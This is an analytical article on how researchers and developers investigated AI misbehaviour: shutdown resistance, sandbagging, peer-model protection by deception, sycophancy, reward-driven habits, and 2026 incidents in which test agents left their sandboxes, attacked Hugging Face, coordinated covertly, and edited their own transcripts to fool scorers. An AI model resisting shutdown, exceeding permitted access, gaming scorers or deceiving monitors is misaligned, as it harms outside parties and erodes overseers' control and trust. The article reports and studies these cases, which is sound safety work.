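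Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to possible dangers, but insist on replication. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, but is probably cheating if it happens on every important point. They reject the argument that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be serious, since people can take precautions against a danger without claiming to have proved it.

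### How far a chain of thought counts as testimony

Google DeepMind found its explanation by reading the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. Researchers can measure how reliable such reasoning is by asking a model the same question with and without a hint at the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had used a hint revealed this in only 1% to 20% of cases. Summerfield and colleagues put the figure for such experiments at 20% to 30%. A 2026 study by Young, also cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 12 models with published weights and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. The way a model had been trained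 predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that self-preservation played a part in a run, then finds no mention of it in the chain of thought. If the model mentions such influences 20% of the time when they are present, the probability drops only to 44%. If it mentions them 89.9% of the time, the probability drops to 9%. This rough calculation assumes that models mention motives as often as they mention hints, which nobody has established.

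The hint test measures omissions, so it does not show whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that mattered. The previous section's experiments with Kimi K2.5 showed how misleading those reasons can be. Gemini's remarks about finishing its task would therefore have been weak evidence on their own. They became useful because they led to the correct prediction that Gemini would comply once the priorities were clear. Aditya and Gerson likewise recommend reading the chain of thought for possible explanations, then testing them by changing the conditions.

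In a companion article, the same two researchers, writing as Gerson and Aditya, applied this to another apparent case of self-preservation. DeepSeek-R1 read in a file that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of a set of arithmetic questions right. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could have got nearly all of them right. In its reasoning, the model kept quoting a sentence about wanting to find out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that its instructions were to do badly. When the researchers removed the sentence and made the consequences less prominent, the rate fell to between 4% and 7% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 31.6% to zero for o3.

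The two researchers attribute the poor scores entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. The evidence is less clear, because one version labelled the passage about consequences as something models should ignore, and the other moved it to the bottom of the file. A model that cared about being deployed might also have reacted less to a threat it had hardly noticed. Removing only the threat would have been a better test. Both researchers had Rajamanoharan and Nanda as advisers, so their work is not fully independent of Google DeepMind's.

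### Re-runs and newer models

One outside re-run supports both Palisade's and Google DeepMind's measurements. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tested o4-mini with Palisade's published code. With the instruction in the system prompt, the model prevented the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording modelled on Google DeepMind's, it prevented the shutdown in none of 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

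Palisade has since tried the test with a robot. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the robot sometimes resisted shutdown even though its instructions allowed the shutdown. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original experiment with models released in 2026, and the results for o3 or Grok 4 cannot be assumed to apply to them.

In related experiments, researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks that would lead to another model being shut down. According to tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, all seven often protected the other model, although nobody had told them to. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and called the shutdown unethical, while others used deception. The researchers suggested in Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying human behaviour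 or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

A drive to finish tasks cannot explain this result, because protecting the other model meant failing the task. Caution about deleting things could explain part of it. The researchers could test this by replacing the other model with an ordinary database of the same value and seeing whether the models protect that too.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether a company should replace one AI system with another. The model is sometimes the old system and sometimes the candidate, and the test compares its answers in the two roles. If it invents costs of switching when it is the old system but dismisses the same costs when it is the candidate, this suggests a bias towards its own survival. The test does not require a conflict between a task and a shutdown order.

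In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that arose outside such tests, in its own offices. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) ("OpenAI internal model considered restarting itself after learning it would be shut down") reports that an internal model assisting a researcher learned from a chat that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead, it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

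Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this was not misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdowns could make other incidents more serious. A conscientious assistant might do much the same to keep a project going. The model only planned the restart, and OpenAI presumably knows about the plan from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI could test what the plan was for by showing the model the same chat again after its work for the researcher was finished, and checking whether its reasoning still mentioned restarting.

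## How OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins

Palisade suspected that rewards in training had taught some models to resist shutdown, but only the developers could examine those rewards. OpenAI did so when its own models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, which looked to users like fondness. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit from user complaints to a probable cause in training.

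### The first count, after GPT-5.1

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%.

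OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. Such percentages are hard to judge without the original rate, which the company did not publish. An increase from 4 to 11 in every 100,000 answers, for example, would be a rise of 175%, but almost nobody would notice it. Mentioning goblins in metaphors is also harmless, so it was reasonable not to investigate further. But the delay was a problem, because OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it knew where the habit came from.

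Complaints became more specific in March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 quoted three mentions of goblins from a four-message chat, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives another example, "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

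One person who replied to pants2 suggested that the word was a watermark for recognising AI-generated text. Another thought the model had learned to use goblins as shorthand for messy problems, much as engineers talk about gremlins in a machine. If either was right, the word should have turned up in all sorts of conversations.

### Two thirds of the goblins came from one personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which changed the system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

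The difference in rates follows from these two figures:

- Nerdy's share of mentions, divided by its share of responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- The same for all other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342
- Nerdy compared with the rest: 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. A watermark or a general fashion for the word would have spread the mentions much more evenly across responses.

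Two ordinary explanations still remain. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may like fantasy games and bring up goblins themselves, or a model may mention goblins because its prompt asks for playfulness. The change between models makes both less likely. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* cites OpenAI's chart, in which goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, to about 40 times the earlier level. Unless the users or the prompt had changed drastically, the difference must have come from the model.

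### A reward that favoured goblins

Developers train chatbots partly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and partly by reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Palisade had suspected. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score each answer, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. OpenAI had also designed a signal to encourage the Nerdy personality.

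OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word, so differences in users' interests could not affect the result. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

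Chance is a poor explanation for this. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about 1.3% of the time, and less often if there were more datasets.

The comparison does not show that the reward responded to the word itself, because answers with goblins may also contain more jokes, and the reward may have favoured the jokes. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in each answer and scoring it again, but it reported no such test. The distinction may not matter much for the model's habits, since a model rewarded for jokes that often contain goblins will learn to mention goblins too.

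### How the habit spread to other answers

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain the goblins in other conversations. The company therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions went from 1% to 5% of answers with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.05% without it.

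OpenAI concluded that the model had probably carried the habit over from its Nerdy training. That is plausible, but a second reward for lively writing would also have made both rates rise together. The figures from actual use also fit this explanation less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 64% under the default personality, and they fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". The difference may arise because these figures compare two released models rather than stages of training, but OpenAI did not discuss the difference.

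The company also described a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate them and mentions goblins even more. If each round made the word "goblin" 50% more common, it would be 7.6 times as common after five rounds.

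A search of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This confirms that the words had got into the examples but doesn't show how often they appeared. Comparing the examples written by the model with those written by people would show how unusual the number was.

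Researchers outside OpenAI have since tested how such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins. They trained some with a system prompt that gave the model a persona, some with no system prompt, and some with one setup followed by the other.

| Goblin training | Answers with goblins under the persona | Answers with goblins under other prompts |
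|---|---|---|
| With the persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only with the persona hardly affected other answers. But if the model already had the habit in general, further training with the persona strengthened it everywhere. This fits the feedback loop, because reused answers could have given OpenAI's models a slight general habit that later Nerdy training amplified. However, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples, all of which included a goblin, rather than rewarding it. Their experiment shows that a habit can spread this way, but it doesn't show that this happened at OpenAI.

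### What happened when OpenAI removed the suspected causes

So far the evidence from OpenAI's own models was correlational. The company then made several changes, which tested different parts of the explanation.

| Change | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March | Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped | The prompt had brought out many of the goblins |
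| It released GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality | More mentions than GPT-5.4, even leaving out GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers | The habit no longer needed the prompt |
| It told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures unless relevant | No figures published | An instruction can hide a habit without removing its cause |
| It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data | No result reported for a model trained this way | The explanation in terms of rewards remains untested |

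GPT-5.5 could not be used to test the last change because its training had begun before OpenAI made it. A good test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy reward, then compare how often they mention goblins. Comparing the next model with the old one would show less, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, and the two models would differ in many other ways.

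OpenAI calls the reward the root cause. This is a well-supported hypothesis, whereas the habit itself is beyond doubt.

### What outsiders could learn about the goblins

OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April 2026, the day after *Wired* reported on the instruction in Codex. Users had found the instruction in a document on GitHub, where it appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

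*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before the explanation came out, records what outsiders had worked out by then. Arena, a site where people compare AI models, had confirmed the habit from its own traffic, but the cause was harder to find. The post's author asked several GPT models for a creature beginning with G, and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. When asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it gave ten answers, none of which mentioned goblins. The author took these results as evidence against training on human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas brought out the habit. In a later note, the author conceded that the blogger Scott Alexander had been right to suspect that training had overemphasised positive feedback on goblin imagery.

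These tests suggested the wrong conclusion because the models used goblins as metaphors while explaining other things, and the author had mostly asked about creatures and words. Ten answers are also very few, since zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. Asking thousands of everyday questions and counting the mentions of goblins would have been a better test, and anyone with access to the model and some money could have done it. But outsiders could not inspect the rewards or the training examples, or check the 66.7%, without the kind of access an independent reviewer would need.

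### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious change. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company had recognized the problem by Sunday the 27th and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

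OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but praised the longer account of 2 May, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In that account, OpenAI wrote that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its "early assessment" was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

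Restoring the old version undid all of these changes at once. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI had for the goblin reward, but it only shows that something in the update caused the flattery. To find out what, OpenAI would have had to train versions with every combination of the three changes, eight in all. It did not report doing this.

Anyone could see the flattery, and one outsider looked for its cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". That instruction could well have contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI changed both the prompt and the model within about two days, so comparing the prompts could not separate the effects of the two changes.

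Outsiders also had no way to check what OpenAI knew before the release. OpenAI said that tests and trials with a small number of users had looked good and that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found a candidate version too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it. The testers' original notes would show which account is more accurate.

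### Three bugs behind Claude's worse answers

Strange answers can also have causes that have nothing to do with training. In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling these reports from the usual complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

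- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of its requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words probable, so an English answer might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The fault could remove the most probable word from the candidates Claude chooses between.

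The overlap made the bugs hard to find. Some users repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

For the compiler fault, Anthropic wrote a short program that reproduced the error but gave correct results on ordinary processors. It published an image of the code, so specialists with the right chips could examine the fault. This program is stronger evidence of a cause than OpenAI had for either of its cases. But Anthropic confirmed the effect only for Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there as a precaution.

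Outsiders can also compare the post-mortem with Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), dated notes the company posted during the investigation. On 9 September Anthropic listed two bugs there, and three days later it added that one of them also affected Claude Opus 3. The start and end dates in the notes match those in the post-mortem to within about a day. Outsiders could not check the percentages, or Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of high demand. Even Anthropic's own engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, because of privacy rules.

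Anthropic used a more systematic method after another round of complaints in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how its engineers removed lines from the system prompt of its coding tool to measure the effect of each one. They found that a limit on the length of replies had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. This could be chance if they looked at many evaluations, but the drop appeared in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes that less likely. OpenAI's goblin investigation lacked a controlled re-run of this kind. Anthropic's re-run also took much less computing than one for the goblins would have, since deleting a line from a prompt does not require training the model again.

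## AI agents that acted outside their test environments in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents being tested for hacking ability had left their test environments and reached the systems of people and organisations with no part in the tests. These events were more serious than the goblins, which appeared only in ChatGPT's answers, so that OpenAI could investigate them at its own pace and with its own records. Because the agents had reached other parties' systems, those parties held some of the evidence. In one case, the victim announced the attack before the developer knew that its own agents were responsible.

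In these tests, an agent has to break into computers set up for the purpose, often to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The testers switch off some of the safeguards that the public products have, to see what the model could do without them. An agent that attacks its target is following instructions, but investigators had to explain why these agents also attacked systems outside the test.

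### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company did not yet know whose system it was.

OpenAI had already missed several warnings, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out:

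- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym but decided that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an internal server had failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. They put new restrictions in place, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
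- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network prompted another investigation. Staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account in its own investigation. The incident is very well verified because two organisations traced it using separate records. OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

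That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. By 30 July it had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

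Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how readily the models leave a test, because many of the runs may have had no open connection, or had a task the model could solve without one.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic discovered a batch that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. In its later assessment, Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs.

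AISI, a government body that tests AI models, discovered its incident much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later found 19 unauthorised actions, all since 25 July, in 10 of 122 runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to get a person to approve harmful code, but the person refused.

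| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | AISI's security team |
| Delay before the tester knew | 12 days after agents reached the internet | About three months for the earliest incident in the first search | Up to three days |
| Why the agents could reach outside systems | They got round the controls | A misconfiguration left internet access open | AISI had allowed internet access |
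| What the public can read | Reports by Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside reviewers | Two reports and one transcript | A summary and a technical report |

### What the records could show

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, partly from the agent's logs. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* groups them into about 6,280 clusters between 9 July at 02:28 and 13 July at 14:14, an average of more than 160 actions an hour. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

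Hugging Face concluded from these actions that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could read the agents' reasoning and reached a somewhat different conclusion in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not intended them to have, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the flags but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

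OpenAI had not switched on that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's records, however complete they were.

The agents had also tampered with their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made one action look like another. All the cases it found were small experiments, and where the agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they aimed to fool the scorer rather than people. But subtler changes would have been harder to find. A robot company that can edit its own log poses the same problem. A record the agent can't reach, such as AISI's monitoring of network traffic, is much safer, though it may show only that data is leaving.

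A model's written reasoning can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested a monitoring system on the transcript from Mythos 5, in which the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

### Sorting the possible causes

The framework by Ezell and colleagues divides the causes of an agent's behaviour into three groups.

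**System factors** stay the same wherever the agent works. They include the training, the system prompt and the scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its users and tools.

**Contextual factors** are specific to a particular occasion. They include unclear tasks, conflicting or planted instructions, broken tools, and tools with more access than the task needs.

**Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscribers pay repeatedly, choose a riskier payment form than necessary, or forget to handle errors. These terms describe visible mistakes and don't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

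An investigator needs different records for each group:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | |
| User's instructions, web pages and other outside information | | Yes | |
| The model's reasoning, answers and actions, with times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation and a history of changes to the system | Yes | | |
| Details of the tools, their permissions and their errors | | Yes | |
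| Settings and access to the model, to repeat the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Much of this is confidential, so Ezell and colleagues propose leaving the sensitive parts out of incident reports and having developers keep them for investigators. How long developers keep them affects what investigators can examine. In 2025, Anthropic kept user inputs and model outputs for 30 days by default. If it had kept its test transcripts for only that long, those from January and April would have been gone by July.

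### Applying the framework to Anthropic's case

The test setup contributed a great deal to the models' behavior. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompt also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

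In three of the four incidents, the model had also lost its target or failed to solve the task. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked its intended target, a fictional company, without success when it found a real company with almost the same name. An internal research model lost its target because the machine switched itself off after 24 hours. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended.

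The models made different kinds of cognitive error. Opus 4.7 made an error of decision: it recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that attacking it was allowed. Mythos 5 and the internal model treated real systems as imitations, which is an error of understanding. The system factors include whatever in training inclined the models to continue in these circumstances.

The misunderstanding with Irregular is a good candidate for the root cause of the break-ins, since Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. But cutting the connection would not have changed how the models reasoned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that the internet was open on purpose in AISI's test, and Mythos 5 acted against outsiders there too. This behavior has its own root cause, separate from the misunderstanding.

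### Did the models misjudge what was real?

A harmful action alone does not show why the model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that the reason matters because a simple filter may be enough to prevent a mistake, but a model that intends to get past its developer's controls will find a way around the filter.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In the later assessment, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

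It had changed its view after controlled re-runs, in which researchers cut a transcript off shortly before an important decision, edited what the model had seen, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
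| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Internal model | An invented name in place of the real company's | It never backed off, compared with 5.5% of runs before the change |
| Internal model | The statement "this is real" inserted in its own reasoning | It always backed off |
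| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It continued in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It continued in 23% of runs, nearly always only reading |

Stronger signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but hardly affected what it did. This is the best evidence against an honest mistake, because a model that had simply mistaken the internet for a simulation should have acted more cautiously in response. But a model that writes that a target "might" be real may still think a simulation more likely, and the plain statement did stop the original plan. What Mythos 5 took to be real therefore had some effect on its actions, but it needed near certainty before it would stop.

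Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and these copies classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the bias. The copies saw each item without the earlier context, including Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that assurance would need more evidence to conclude that the internet was real. A fairer test would give the copies the original instructions and leave out only the model's own earlier actions.

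Other results don't depend on this comparison. Researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at different points to ask the model about real-world effects. It acknowledged them in up to 88% of its answers just after committing to its plan, but in about 15% about 180 actions later. By then it had seen more signs that the internet was real, so an unbiased reader should have become more worried. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% against 13%).

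When asked whether the target was a real operating company, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. Evidence of the company's age made no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission did. "Misjudged what was real" is therefore the wrong explanation for Opus 4.7.

The re-runs also showed that an encouraging outcome seen in one transcript was rare. In July, Anthropic had noted from that transcript that its newest model, the internal one, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When the run was repeated from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would still have a 57% chance of carrying on after a hundred. If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped.

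### An assigned task taken too far

Anthropic did not find its models dropping the exercise for something else or refusing a chance to end it, as a model with a goal of its own should sometimes do. They kept looking for the flag, did not work with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. When researchers told the internal model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. This makes it unlikely that the model had a reason to attack outsiders other than completing the exercise. Anthropic has not reported the same test for Mythos 5.

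A reminder of the rules also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when it received a message limiting it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the message. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this momentum. The pattern fits a model focused on an assigned task much better than one with a secret plan, which would have little reason to obey a reminder.

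The best short description of Anthropic's incidents is that the models pursued the assigned task too far. This seems to have contributed to their errors about what was real and what was permitted, because they tended to adopt whatever interpretation allowed them to continue.

OpenAI's case fits the description less well. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, since their instructions told them to use one particular weakness in one particular program. Mistaking reality for a simulation therefore explains little here. Some agents also risked failing their own test, or deliberately gave up their chance of passing it, to collect information for the others. It is hard to describe them as pursuing an assigned task, unless the task had become helping the group to cheat. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and METR's reviewers found that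 the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. The review did not cover whether the training caused this inclination.

Even so, the agents showed no sign of trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it requested only a simulation of that command.

AISI is more cautious about motive. It says the agents acted to complete their task, but it can't yet tell when they understood they were dealing with the real world. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still exceeded what was permitted, so an impossible task can't fully explain the behavior.

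All three cases include impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. To measure how much this matters, testers could give the same model a solvable and an unsolvable version of an exercise in a sealed copy of the internet, and compare how often it leaves the permitted area in each.

Anthropic tested its models in simulated exercises that could only be solved by breaking the rules. Claude Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Another AI system was trying to provoke such actions, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. The exercises did not test what a model does when it wrongly concludes that a real situation is fake.

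### The search for a cause in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. Anthropic tested the idea with a simplified imitation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit such flaws did so in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5 or OpenAI's models.

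Anthropic also searched its training records and found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% towards the end. If training had directly rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused bad behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation, mostly when a fault had made the task's intended solution unavailable. These episodes look very much like the later incidents, but Anthropic does not know whether so few could have caused them, and it found no single root cause.

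According to OpenAI's account, agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and the internal model that led the attack was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. The model may have learned from this that looking for other agents is useful. Training a copy without those episodes would test this.

### What the outside reviewers examined

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

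The parties agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message board in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers were also not asked how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

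Shortly before the review, METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access that the organisation considers necessary, and its review of OpenAI fell well short of it:

| Access for a thorough investigation | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
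| Complete transcripts or the original environment | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Longer conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data (for the most thorough investigations) | Outside the agreed scope |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The reviewers at OpenAI could establish what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down. They would have had to change the training, or at least run the main model again, to find the root cause, but OpenAI had cut off access to that model after the incident. Their report is a good check on OpenAI's description of events but hardly tests its explanation of why the model behaved this way.

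There was also far too much material for the reviewers to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check.

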